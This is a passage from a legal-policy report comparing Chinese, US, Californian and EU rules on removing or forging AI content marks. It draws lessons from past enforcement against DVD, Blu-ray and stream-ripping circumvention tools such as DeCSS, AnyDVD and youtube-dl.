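China's tool ban is a single clause in Article 10, which bars anyone from providing tools or services for others to maliciously remove, alter, fabricate or conceal AI marks. The clause has no test of a tool's main purpose and no protection for dual-use tools. An official could read it as covering only suppliers who mean to help with malicious conduct, or as covering any supplier whose product somebody uses maliciously, which would put suppliers of ordinary photo editors at risk.

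The AI Labeling Act is much more specific. It uses the three tests from section 1201, the copyright rule on digital locks, and adds conditions to each. As in that section, meeting one test is enough.

| Test | Section 1201 | AI Labeling Act |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The maker designed or produced the tool primarily for circumvention | The same for removing or forging marks, and somebody also promotes the tool for that purpose, with an intent or substantial likelihood of deceiving a third party |
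| Other uses | The tool has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention | The tool has only limited commercial or expressive uses apart from removing or forging marks, and somebody promotes it for those purposes |
| Marketing | The supplier knowingly markets it for circumvention, alone or with somebody else | The same for removing or forging marks, with an intent to deceive a third party |

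Promotion matters much more under the AI Labeling Act than in copyright law. Section 1201 bans a program built only to break locks even if its author never advertises it, but an unpromoted program built only to remove watermarks would be legal under the AI Labeling Act because it would pass all three tests. Courts would have to decide whether a plain description on a code-sharing site counts as promotion. If it does not, most free removal code might be outside the ban.

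The design and marketing tests require deception, but the middle test does not. A website that only strips AI marks, and advertises that it does, would therefore be illegal even if the owner sincerely thought customers just wanted tidier pictures. A photo editor with many other uses would be illegal only if it met the design or marketing test. Advertising it as a way to remove the Sora logo would not be enough to meet the marketing test, because the plaintiff would also have to prove an intent to deceive. The maker could answer that people crop out logos for many reasons.

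The AI Labeling Act also covers fewer ways of supplying a tool than Section 1201 does. It prohibits making a tool, importing it or offering it to the public, while Section 1201 also prohibits providing it or "otherwise" trafficking in it. The bill therefore seems not to cover someone who privately passes on a remover that someone else made.

Neither the COPIED Act nor California law bans tools for removing marks, but California's other rules may apply to some of them. Many programs that defeat invisible watermarks have a generative model redraw the picture. Such a program arguably fits the state's definition of a generative AI system. A person who produces such a system and makes it publicly accessible in California must put a hidden mark in whatever it creates or alters, so the producer of a remover that fits the definition would have to make it add a new AI mark to every picture it cleaned.

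Before September 2026, this argument would have had little practical value, because the act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 deleted that threshold. The supplier of a remover could still reply that the program makes only a "minor modification," which the act exempts. That category includes cropping, sharpening, changes of color and "denoising," which is how some removers work. The act may mean only audio denoising, however, since the phrase also mentions background noise. An exemption is easier to claim under European law, because Article 50 exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning, and a good watermark remover changes as little as it can.

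From January 1, 2027, California also bars sites that offer AI models for download from knowingly making available a generative system that fails to place the required marks. This matters because someone whose generator doesn't mark its outputs doesn't need a tool to remove marks.

### Adding a false mark

The Chinese ban on malicious fabrication covers forged marks, and the accompanying tool ban covers tools for forging them. Article 10 also prohibits harming other people's lawful rights through improper labeling. An aide who put an AI label on a genuine photograph to discredit it would struggle to argue that the act was not malicious.

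Each of the AI Labeling Act's three prohibitions deals with forgery. The first prohibits adding a false disclosure in connection with the circumvention or falsification of a mark "required under section 2." It seems to cover the aide's false mark, although the drafting is awkward because the bill requires no mark on a genuine photograph. A court would probably accept a fake copy of the required mark as a falsification of it. The second prohibition expressly covers real content with an AI mark, but only if the distributor benefits financially.

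The bill would also require large platforms to make a good-faith effort to counter the "liar's dividend," the advantage a person gains by falsely calling genuine content AI-generated. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would recommend methods with advice from a working group. The platforms' duty would be largely undefined until then.

The COPIED Act's ban on altering or tampering with provenance information applies only to content that already has some, so adding an AI mark to an unmarked photograph does not seem to violate it.

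California has no rule against individuals who forge marks, but it tries to make forging harder. AB 2713 lets platforms satisfy one of their duties by offering a download of a file's provenance data, provided it is in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content. The earlier law instead let platforms offer the content and its data together. SB 1000 requires the hidden mark to resist tampering as well as removal.

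### Platforms that strip marks

Bans on individuals don't cover platforms that strip marks while processing uploads. California has the most detailed rule for these platforms. From January 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data or digital signatures from content that people upload, view or download there, to the extent that avoiding this is technically feasible. AB 2713 extended the rule to downloads. The rule applies to social media, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users.

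The word "knowingly" probably doesn't excuse much, because a platform whose engineers know that its image compression deletes metadata would find it hard to plead ignorance. A more important limit is that the rule covers only data that follows, or works with, the widely adopted specifications of an established standards body. Content Credentials should qualify, but a company's proprietary watermark may not, even though it is more likely to survive the upload. The rule also excludes provenance data that could identify a user, and platforms do not have to keep personal information.

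The two federal bills are stricter. Neither makes a large platform's liability depend on knowledge or intent to deceive, and neither includes California's technical feasibility exception in the ban itself. On a literal reading, a platform whose old software strips provenance information would be in violation from the first upload. The COPIED Act would prohibit a platform from removing provenance information or separating it from the content so that users cannot reach it. It covers platforms with $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users in at least three of the previous twelve months. The AI Labeling Act would cover platforms with ten million monthly US users or $1.5 billion in revenue, and would extend the duty to content that moves from one platform to another.

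China requires platforms to put labels back on AI content. A platform must check each file's metadata and display a label if it finds an AI mark. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no declaration either, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. In all three cases, it also writes new metadata into the file. If someone deletes the metadata but misses another trace, the platform may therefore mark the content again.

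European rules require the least of platforms. Slaughter and May describes the code as encouraging them to preserve metadata on uploads, which creates no duty to do so. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, does require large platforms to reduce systemic risks. The firm thinks it is unclear whether a platform, a provider or someone else would be liable if a person removed a well-made mark and spread the deepfake widely.

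### Marks that are hard to remove

A legislature can also require the company that makes the mark to make it hard to remove. SB 1000 requires a hidden mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with." Ordinary metadata can hardly meet that standard alone, since a screenshot doesn't preserve it. But the duty applies only where technically feasible, which leaves companies and courts to argue over what current watermarks can do. SB 1000 also dropped the earlier requirement that companies offer users a visible label.

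The EU code goes into more technical detail. For pictures, audio and video, it generally requires two layers, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets the AI Act's requirements (Bontcheva and colleagues). Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no watermark. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the marks and detectors must keep working after ordinary processing, such as cropping, and after deliberate attempts to remove the marks. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that its marks are good enough.

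China's requirements are weaker on this point because they make metadata the mandatory hidden mark and only encourage watermarks. China has the broadest ban on removing marks, but almost anyone can remove metadata.

A company's marks are also of little use if its business customers can switch them off. California's original law therefore told AI companies to require by contract that licensees keep the marking function. If a company learned that a licensee had disabled it, the company had 96 hours to revoke the license. SB 1000 replaced this with a procedure that Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) summarizes:

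1. An AI company that knows an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorization or send a notice.
2. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and supplying it, and to tell the company which it did.
3. If the licensee does not report back, or reports that it did neither, the company must inform the state's attorney general.

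Companies do not have to look for violations. The procedure works better with commercial customers, who have a contract and an address, than with the users of an openly released model, which thousands of people may have downloaded anonymously. The company is also unlikely to notice someone who disables the marking on a private copy and never offers the system to others.

Both California and the EU code require companies to provide a way to check for their marks, generally free of charge. The checker can also help an attacker, who can keep altering a picture until the checker stops finding the mark. SB 1000 lets companies restrict access to the checker to prevent malicious use. The EU code lets a company limit its detector for plain text to verified experts, though the stated reason is that text watermarks may be less reliable.

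### Researchers, libraries and the police

Of the five texts, only the AI Labeling Act has a general research exemption. It lets researchers acting in good faith remove, add or tamper with marks to test or improve the marks or the detectors. The exemption does not mention making or sharing tools. Since the bill does not outright ban individuals from removing, adding or tampering with marks, the exemption largely covers conduct that would have been lawful anyway.

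The bill also exempts nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions from its prohibitions other than the tool ban. A library or archive must be open to the public or to outside researchers to qualify. An institution that willfully breaks the rules for profit, or to further another legal wrong, is liable for damages the first time and loses the exemption if it does so again. Authorized law enforcement and intelligence work is exempt from all three prohibitions. The bill protects anyone's ability to read a mark, so a company could not use section 3 to stop people from building a detector.

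The COPIED Act has a far narrower exception, which lets a platform remove provenance information for research into its own security. The main ban covers only unfair or deceptive practices, so an outside researcher would have to argue that their work was neither. A researcher in China would similarly have to argue that they did not act "maliciously." California and the EU have no general ban, so researchers there need no exception, though a provider's terms of use could still bind those who use its generator.

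### Enforcement and penalties

Under the AI Labeling Act, the FTC would enforce the duties to mark content and preserve marks, while the US attorney general, state attorneys general and other authorized state officials could sue over violations of section 3. An AI company or large platform could also sue under that section if someone used its system or service in a violation that harmed it. People deceived by a fake could not sue, nor could the person it depicted. State officials and companies would have to give notice before suing where feasible, and could not start a case against a defendant whom the US attorney general was already suing over the same violation.

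The bill takes its damages from copyright law but drops the minimums. A court could award up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, product, offer or service performed, or up to $25,000 for each violation. A website that carried out 10,000 removals could in theory owe $25 million under the first measure. The rules on repeat violations, innocent violators and court orders also follow copyright law, but the bill has no criminal penalties.

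The COPIED Act would let the FTC, the states and certain owners of rights in "covered content" sue. The bill defines covered content as a digital version of a work of authorship. A purely machine-made picture is not a work of authorship under American law, so no private owner could sue over one, though the FTC and the states still could. Owners who sue could recover their actual losses and legal costs, but the bill sets no fixed sum for those who cannot prove a loss.

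California's usual penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue. If courts counted only days, a platform that stripped marks for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is not much for a large company. The total could be much higher if each stripped file were its own violation, but the statute is unclear on that.

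The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists the same ceiling for failing to meet the marking duty. But only providers and deployers can break Article 50, so someone like Ben, who merely strips a mark from a picture he found, faces no fine under it.

China's rules set no fine of their own. Article 13 leaves violations to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, which are to handle them under other laws. The penalty for selling a tool that removes AI marks therefore depends on which agency takes the case and which law it applies.

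## Court cases against sellers of circumvention products

Copyright owners have sued commercial sellers under the American ban on circumvention tools since about 1999, and prosecutors have brought criminal cases under it since 2001. Established American companies that lost in court stopped selling. Sellers abroad often ignored the rulings or reopened under another name, although some were prosecuted. In most of these cases, people who wanted to break the same digital lock could still find another product.

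### DVD copiers on American shelves

Film studios encrypt DVDs with a system called CSS and give the keys only to licensed makers of players. 321 Studios, a company near St. Louis, sold DVD X Copy, a program that decrypted a film and copied it to a blank disc. An Associated Press story carried by News On 6 (2004) reported that the company had nearly 400 employees in early 2004 and expected sales of close to $200 million for the year.

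321 Studios asked a federal court in California in 2002 to declare one of its programs legal, and seven film studios countersued (Metz, *DVD XCopy Maker Shuts Doors*, 2004). The company argued that its customers had a fair use right to back up discs they had bought, and that it had not designed the software primarily for circumvention. Judge Susan Illston ruled for the film studios on February 19, 2004, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. District Court Enjoins 321 Studios* (2004). The ban on circumvention tools applies to the product itself, so a buyer's good reason for copying a film did not give 321 the right to sell the software.

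321 appealed but could not afford to carry on, because the injunction had cut off its income. By March it was telling the court about layoffs, according to Stanford CIS (2004), a law school center. It could sell only what Metz calls "severely crippled versions" of the program. It closed in early August, days after a New York judge also banned its copier for computer games. The owners then settled with the studios, agreeing to stop selling DVD copying software worldwide and to make "a substantial financial payment", according to a Reuters report on CDRinfo. The parties did not disclose the sum.

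Hachman (2004) reported in *DVD X Copy Software Resurfaces* that a website based in Taiwan was offering DVD X Copy for sale again within about a week of the closure. The site may have been a fraud, since its "secure" order page seemed to use no encryption. AnyDVD, a rival program that a company in Antigua had been selling since July 2003, was a more serious substitute.

RealNetworks, a media software company, tried a more cautious design. Its RealDVD program, which went on sale in September 2008 for about $30, saved a film to the user's hard drive but kept the copy encrypted and let it play only on a few computers registered to that user. RealNetworks also had a CSS license, which it thought allowed this. The studios sued immediately, and a judge halted sales within days. In August 2009 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel issued a preliminary injunction, finding that RealDVD probably violated the tool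 ban and that RealNetworks had probably broken its license. The company settled in March 2010. It paid $4.5 million toward the studios' legal costs, gave up the product permanently and refunded about 2,700 customers.

RealDVD was probably less useful for piracy than its competitors, since a copy would not play on a stranger's computer. Free programs that removed the encryption remained easy to find. The ban took away the tool with the most safeguards because its maker had a known address and a business to lose.

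### Criminal cases against foreign sellers

ElcomSoft, a Moscow software company, sold the Advanced eBook Processor, which removed restrictions from e-books in Adobe's format. The program cost about $99 and let buyers print a book, copy it to another device or have a computer read it aloud. Selling it was apparently legal in Russia. Adobe complained to the American companies that hosted ElcomSoft's website and processed its payments, and ElcomSoft withdrew the program within weeks of its release in June 2001. It had sold a few dozen copies at most.

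In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, an ElcomSoft programmer who had worked on the software, shortly after he spoke about e-book security at the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas. He spent about three weeks in jail. Adobe withdrew its support for the case after protests, but prosecutors continued. They later agreed to drop the charges against Sklyarov in return for his testimony, and they tried ElcomSoft instead.

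In December 2002 a jury in San Jose acquitted ElcomSoft on every count. The criminal provision requires willfulness, so prosecutors had to show that the company knew it was breaking the law. The foreman told reporters that the jurors thought the program was illegal but were not convinced that ElcomSoft had meant to break the law. Liability under the Chinese rules on AI marks depends on malice, so a seller accused under them might make a similar defense.

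Prosecutors had much more success against Team Xecuter, a group that sold chips and software for running pirated games on the Nintendo Switch and other consoles. The group worked across several countries and sold through resellers. Gary Bowser, a Canadian, handled its publicity. The Dominican Republic, where he was living, deported him to the United States in 2020. He pleaded guilty in 2021 to conspiracy and to trafficking in circumvention devices, and a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 40 months in prison in February 2022.

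Bowser owed Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and another $10 million from a civil suit, although he said he had earned only about $320,000 from the group over seven years. Neither of the two men charged with him, one French and one Chinese, appears to have stood trial in the United States. The group stopped updating its products after the arrests, and the prosecution ended its business, but unbranded copies of its Switch chips went on sale soon afterwards.

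### AnyDVD and DVDFab

SlySoft, the maker of AnyDVD, was based in Antigua, which had its own ban on circumvention products. Tribbey's *AACS LA Marks Legal Victory vs. SlySoft* reports that prosecutors there first used the law's criminal provisions 11 years after it passed. AACS LA, the industry consortium that licenses the encryption on Blu-ray discs, filed the complaint. In February 2014 a court found SlySoft's owner guilty on six charges and fined him $5,000 for each, but the company kept selling. TorrentFreak's *Popular Blu-Ray Ripper Shuts Down Following Legal Pressure* reports that SlySoft had sold tens of thousands of copies of AnyDVD, so the $30,000 in fines came to perhaps a dollar or two per copy.

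SlySoft shut down in early 2016, after AACS LA had reminded the US government about it. Its developers lived in several countries and still had access to its systems. Just over a week later, they released a new version of its software under the name RedFox, now based in Belize, as TorrentFreak's *AnyDVD is Back But Don't Call Us Pirates, Developer Says* describes. Existing customers could keep using their licenses. RedFox lasted about eight years. Its last stable release dates from July 2024, and its website has since gone offline.

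AACS LA also sued the Chinese makers of a similar program, DVDFab, in New York. They did not respond at first, and in 2014 the judge issued a default injunction. Vice reported that the order required domain registries to disable DVDFab's addresses and barred payment companies such as PayPal and Visa from serving it. The order also covered the company's accounts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

DVDFab then asked the court to limit the order to the United States and promised to stop doing business with American customers. AACS LA showed that Americans could still get the software through new domains, and the court extended the order, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Court Extends Global Shutdown of DVD Ripping Software* (2015). TorrentFreak's *DVDFab Has Ignored Court's Shut Down Order, AACS Says* reports that AACS LA later accused DVDFab of ignoring the extended order too and asked for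 a penalty of $10,000 a day. DVDFab's software was still on sale a decade later.

Such orders at least make a seller harder to find and pay. But a customer who knows the product's name can search for its new address, and the seller can switch to a payment company that ignores American court orders.

### Sites that copy music from YouTube

A stream ripper is a website or program that saves a video or its soundtrack from a streaming service as an ordinary file. Most of the websites are free and earn money from advertising. YouTube hides the address of each media file with what the record companies call a "rolling cipher", an encryption method that changes periodically. The companies regard this as a lock under section 1201.

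In 2016, record labels sued the German operator of YouTube-mp3, then probably the largest site for converting streams into downloadable files. A year later he settled, closed the site and handed over its domain.

The companies sued Tofig Kurbanov, who ran FLVTO.biz and 2conv.com from Russia, in Virginia in 2018. The trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the court had no jurisdiction over him. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2020, largely because the sites had tens of millions of American visitors and earned advertising money from them. Kurbanov then refused to hand over the sites' records and stopped taking part in the case. In 2022 the court awarded the companies about $82.9 million by default, which they have little prospect of collecting while he and his assets stay in Russia.

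The award covered 1,618 recordings, at $50,000 each for copyright infringement and $1,250 each for circumvention. Circumvention made up about $2 million, or 2.4% of the total. Someone who strips the mark from an AI-generated picture usually infringes no copyright, so a plaintiff under a law on AI marks would receive only the circumvention part of such an award, unless that law set higher damages.

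Yout, an American stream ripper run by Johnathan Nader, has stayed in business by suing first. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the major record companies, had sent Google notices that led it to remove many of Yout's links from search results. According to *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025), Nader said this hurt the site's advertising revenue considerably. In 2020 Yout asked a federal court in Connecticut to declare its service lawful. The judge dismissed the case in 2022 because Yout had failed to show that it did not circumvent YouTube's protection.

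Yout appealed to the Second Circuit, which heard arguments in February 2024 but had not ruled by spring 2026. By then the Supreme Court had decided Cox v. Sony, which narrowed internet providers' liability for their customers' infringements. TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees* reports that Yout argued the same logic should protect a service with lawful uses. The RIAA replied that section 1201 is separate from ordinary infringement law and can prohibit a product despite its lawful uses. The RIAA's reading fits the statute better, since Congress wrote the tool ban because the general test for copying devices was lenient.

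### The claims against Suno

Record companies accuse Suno, an AI company that generates songs from text prompts, of using circumvention tools rather than selling them, so their claim rests on the ban on the act of circumvention. The companies had sued Suno for training its model on their recordings, and during that case they asked it in writing where its training data came from. Suno replied in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with free programs, including youtube-dl and its successor yt-dlp.

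The companies might never have learned this without the copyright suit, which supports the old argument that acts of circumvention are hard to discover. The ban on circumvention tools had also not stopped a company that would later be worth billions of dollars from getting one for free.

Suno's defense is that the act ban covers only locks on access. Anyone can play the songs on YouTube for free, so in Suno's view the rolling cipher merely prevents copying, and no law forbids a person to get past a lock of that kind. On August 18, 2026, Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, allowed the claim to proceed. The judge took three principles from earlier cases:

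- A lock can control access even if many people are allowed through it. A DVD is still locked although anyone with a licensed player can watch it.
- A lock does not control access if people can readily reach the work by another route that avoids it, as in Lexmark.
- Using the authorized route without permission is not circumvention. A person who logs in with somebody else's password has not broken the lock.

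The companies say YouTube's own player has to get through the cipher to play a song, which would make that player the only authorized route. But Saylor noted that nobody had yet established how the downloading programs work. Only evidence can settle whether they use a key that YouTube itself issues, bypass the cipher, or do something in between.

Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that the companies want up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention and up to $150,000 for each recording infringed. The suit covers 560 recordings. If a court counted one act of circumvention per recording, the maximum would be $1.4 million for circumvention and $84 million for infringement, a split about as lopsided as the one in the award against Kurbanov.

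Saylor refused to let the companies add some 61,000 recordings to the case, and they filed a second suit in September. In its October 20 answer, Suno again admitted using yt-dlp and pleaded fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). A New York judge has let the same type of claim proceed against Udio, another music generator, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether the defendants broke the law.

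Even a win for Suno on this point would not necessarily save Yout, because the tool ban covers both kinds of lock.

### A garage door opener and a search engine

Companies have also tried to use the tool ban against competitors. Chamberlain made garage door openers whose remote control sent a different code each time, so a burglar could not record and replay the signal. Skylink sold a cheaper universal remote that opened the same doors without using Chamberlain's changing code. Chamberlain argued that the code controlled access to the small copyrighted program inside the opener, which would make Skylink's remote an illegal circumvention device.

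The Federal Circuit rejected this argument in August 2004. People who had bought an opener were entitled to use the program in it, and opening a garage door did not infringe the program's copyright. The court held that the ban on circumvention tools applies only where the access has a reasonable relationship to the rights that copyright protects. The Ninth Circuit later refused to read that limit into the statute in MDY, the case about the game bot, so the limit does not apply nationwide.

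Skylink won, and its remote stayed on the market, but only after a lawsuit that a smaller company might not have been able to afford. Attempts to stretch section 1201 continue. Google used it to sue SerpApi, a company that sells data scraped from Google's search results. *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (Masnick, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit but left Google free to refile.

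A law on AI marks could invite similar suits. An AI company might use its right to sue under the AI Labeling Act against a rival whose photo editor fails to preserve the company's marks. The court in Chamberlain could rely on the purpose of copyright, but that would not help the rival here. The rival would have to rely on the bill's own conditions on promotion and deception, which would probably protect it if the editor had plenty of other uses.

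### Does the seller's location explain the outcome?

| Product or service | Defendant's location | Business model | Result in court | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD X Copy | Missouri | Software sold in shops and online | Injunction and undisclosed settlement, 2004 | Company closed |
| RealDVD | Washington State | Paid software | Injunction, 2009; $4.5 million settlement, 2010 | Withdrawn for good |
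| Yout | Connecticut | Website with ads and paid features | Lost in trial court, 2022; appealed | Still operating in 2026 |
| Suno (a user of tools, not a seller) | Massachusetts | AI music service | Claim allowed to proceed, 2026 | The free tools remain available |
| Skylink's remote | Canada | Hardware sold in shops | Won, 2004 | Stayed on sale |
| YouTube-mp3 | Germany | Free website with ads | Settlement, 2017 | Closed |
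| Advanced eBook Processor | Russia | Paid download | Acquittal, 2002 | Withdrawn before the arrest |
| Team Xecuter's chips | Several countries | Hardware and software sold through resellers | 40 months in prison and $14.5 million owed, 2022 | Group collapsed; copies of its chips on sale |
| AnyDVD | Antigua, then Belize | Paid licenses | $30,000 fine, 2014 | Closed in 2016, back in little over a week |
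| DVDFab | China | Paid licenses | Default injunction, 2014, extended in 2015 | Moved to new domains |
| FLVTO and 2conv | Russia | Free websites with ads | $82.9 million by default, 2022 | Owner out of reach in Russia |

The cases in the table mostly support the idea that a tool ban removes commercial suppliers within a court's reach but has less effect on other suppliers. 321 Studios and RealNetworks gave up their products, while DVDFab's makers could continue despite the inconvenience of an American injunction.

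The outcomes seem to depend on whether a court can reach something the seller needs, such as its staff, bank account or payment processor, and whether the law clearly covers the product. Nationality alone doesn't explain them. YouTube-mp3 was foreign but closed, probably because its operator lived in a country where the record companies could have pursued him. ElcomSoft won its trial but had already lost its American web host and payment processor. Team Xecuter fell apart because one of its members lived in a country that would hand him over. Yout is American but has kept operating, partly because courts still haven't settled whether YouTube's cipher counts as a lock.

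The cases provide very little evidence about anonymous sellers, because a plaintiff who cannot identify a seller rarely reaches a judgment. They also provide better evidence about individual products than about the whole market. AnyDVD was already available when 321 Studios lost, and its successor outlasted 321 by two decades.

Enforcement was also slow. Litigation took two years to get DVD X Copy off the shelves, and Team Xecuter had operated for well over seven years before the arrests. A late injunction can still help a studio, because people keep buying old films. But a fake video may have done its damage before a plaintiff finds out who sold the tool that removed its mark, though closing the seller could still prevent later fakes. RealDVD was the exception, because the studios were watching for the launch and stopped sales within days.

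### Products that nobody launched

A list of lawsuits leaves out companies that considered making a circumvention product but dropped the idea after asking their lawyers, and small sellers who quit after a threatening letter. If there were many of these, the ban works better than the cases suggest. The sellers who end up in court are disproportionately those least likely to be deterred, because they thought the law was on their side, like 321 Studios and Yout, or thought it couldn't be enforced against them, like DVDFab's makers.

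The record is also biased in the other direction, because copyright owners choose whom to sue and tend to prefer defendants they can find and expect to beat. A seller who seems impossible to locate may never appear in the record, so the record probably makes enforcement against known sellers look more typical than it is.

Music CDs give a rough idea of the products that the ban may have kept off the market. Most CDs have no encryption, and in the early 2000s Apple and Microsoft both gave away programs that copied them to a computer in a few clicks. Neither company offered a program for copying encrypted films on DVD, although 321's sales show that many customers wanted one. Fear of section 1201 is a likely reason, but makers of DVD players also had to accept the CSS license, and both companies wanted good relations with the studios. The comparison therefore suggests that the ban kept easy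 film copying out of mainstream software, but it can't separate the ban's effect from that of the license contracts.

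## What happened to free circumvention code after takedowns

A free circumvention program often has no company, bank account or office that a court can reach. Volunteers publish its source code, and anyone can copy it and post it elsewhere. A court can order one site to delete the code, but it can't recall copies already made.

Four Microsoft engineers made a general argument about this problem in a 2002 paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. Biddle, England and colleagues used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to copied discs and passwords sent by email. They assumed that a few users will always get a popular work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. One extraction then supplies everyone, because each person who receives a copy can pass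 it on. They expected setbacks for the darknet, but concluded that "the darknet genie will not be put back into the bottle."

That argument was about films and songs, but it also applies to the programs that break the locks. Unlike a decrypted film, which plays for as long as anybody keeps the file, such a program fails once the lock changes, unless somebody updates it. A takedown that leaves thousands of copies online could still do some good if it drives away the people who maintain the program.

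### DeCSS

In late September 1999, Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online reverse-engineered a licensed DVD player to learn how the CSS encryption on DVDs worked. They wrote DeCSS, a small Windows program that saved a film to the hard drive without encryption, and Johansen posted it on his website. The film studios noticed in October and sent letters to sites that carried it. According to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, some of those sites removed the program, but by the next summer hundreds of others claimed to offer it.

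One of the sites belonged to Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*. The studios sued him in January 2000, and Judge Lewis Kaplan quickly ordered him to stop posting DeCSS. Corley obeyed, but he kept a list of links to other copies and urged readers to post more. By July the list had nearly 500 entries. In August Kaplan banned the links as well. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2001) affirmed the order and rejected Corley's free-speech defense.

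Corley had argued that an injunction would be pointless because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this argument troubled him, but he reasoned that if wide copying were a defense, every defendant would have a motive to encourage it. He also thought that a busy site could still supply people who did not yet have the program. These are good reasons to stop one defendant from adding to a harm that others are already causing, but they don't imply that DeCSS would become scarce.

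DeCSS was easier to get than to use for piracy. The studios' expert downloaded it in seconds and decrypted *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes. He then spent another 10 to 20 hours compressing the film to fit on a blank CD and lining up the sound with the picture again.

In December 1999, the body that licensed CSS sued Andrew Bunner and many other people in California under trade secret law for posting the code. It won a preliminary injunction, and in 2003 the state's Supreme Court held that such an order could be constitutional if CSS was still a secret. In February 2004 a lower appeals court found that it was not, because the code had spread too far before the injunction. Kaplan had refused to treat this copying as a defense under section 1201, which bans a tool however common it has become, but it defeated the California case because trade secret law protects only secrets.

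Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen under a law against breaking into data. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, and an appeals court upheld the acquittal that December, because he had bought the discs and was entitled to watch them. Norway had no ban on circumvention tools at the time.

DVD decryption later became an ordinary software feature. VideoLAN, a French nonprofit, includes a decryption library called libdvdcss in the Windows and Mac versions of VLC, a free media player that people have downloaded billions of times. Some projects are more cautious. Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of the Linux operating system, leave the library out of their standard installations, so users have to fetch it themselves. HandBrake, a free video converter, does not include it either.

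The studios couldn't respond by changing the encryption on DVDs, because existing players couldn't have played the new discs. By the time of Kaplan's ruling, the studios had released more than 4,000 films on DVD in the United States, and over five million American households owned players. Because the encryption stayed the same, volunteers had to break it only once.

### The AACS key

For the next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, the industry chose AACS, an encryption system that lets the licensing body AACS LA replace leaked keys. In February 2007, code breakers found a 16-byte key that unlocked most of the discs then on sale, and people began sharing it on the web, according to Dark Reading's *Effort to take down hack postings results in crippling rebellion*.

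AACS LA responded with demand letters. Its notice to Google, reproduced in Search Engine Land's *Digg Gives In To User Revolt*, took the tool ban's language about products designed for circumvention and applied it to web pages that showed the key. Princeton CITP's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key* describes how Digg, a site where users recommended web pages to one another, took legal advice and started deleting entries that pointed to the key. Its users then rebelled and posted the key all over the site. Digg's management gave in, promising to stop the deletions and accept the consequences. A student project from Stanford University's 2006–07 academic year reported that Google found more than 1,240,000 pages for the key.

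That figure reflects anger more than circumvention, because the key was only a number and most people who posted it probably had no program to use it with. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote on Freedom to Tinker that the key was a natural choice for civil disobedience, because posting it did no actual harm and many others were doing it too. Still, the letters failed to suppress the key and made it far better known.

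Replacing keys worked better than sending takedown letters. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the makers of WinDVD and PowerDVD, the two players exploited in the first attacks, had already issued corrected versions. New discs would disable the old versions. The article questioned why AACS LA had started a public dispute over tools that would soon stop working. But discs already on sale remained unprotected, and Freedom to Tinker estimated that each round of key replacement would take at least several weeks. SlySoft, the company behind AnyDVD, could extract keys from several players in advance and release them one at a time.

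This kind of race suits a supplier with paying customers better than it suits volunteers, though a court has some chance of reaching such a supplier. VLC plays encrypted DVDs immediately, but to play encrypted Blu-ray discs, users generally have to find and install the keys themselves. The renewable keys probably explain more of that difference than the letters do, although legal risk is a likely reason VideoLAN supplies no keys.

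### youtube-dl

youtube-dl is a free program that saves video and audio from YouTube and many other sites. Its developers kept the code on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's open-source software. Each project there has a repository, which holds its files and their history, and other users can make linked copies called forks. On October 23, 2020, GitHub disabled the youtube-dl repository after a complaint from the RIAA, which objected that the program got around YouTube's rolling cipher and that its test files referred to copyrighted songs.

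Developers reacted much as Digg's users had, posting copies on GitHub and its rival GitLab (The Next Web, 2020). ZDNet's *GitHub reinstates youtube-dl library after EFF intervention* reports that the source code even appeared attached to the RIAA's own notice, and that GitHub warned people that they could lose their accounts if they kept uploading it. The program's website stayed online, so the removal did little to hinder users who knew of the site.

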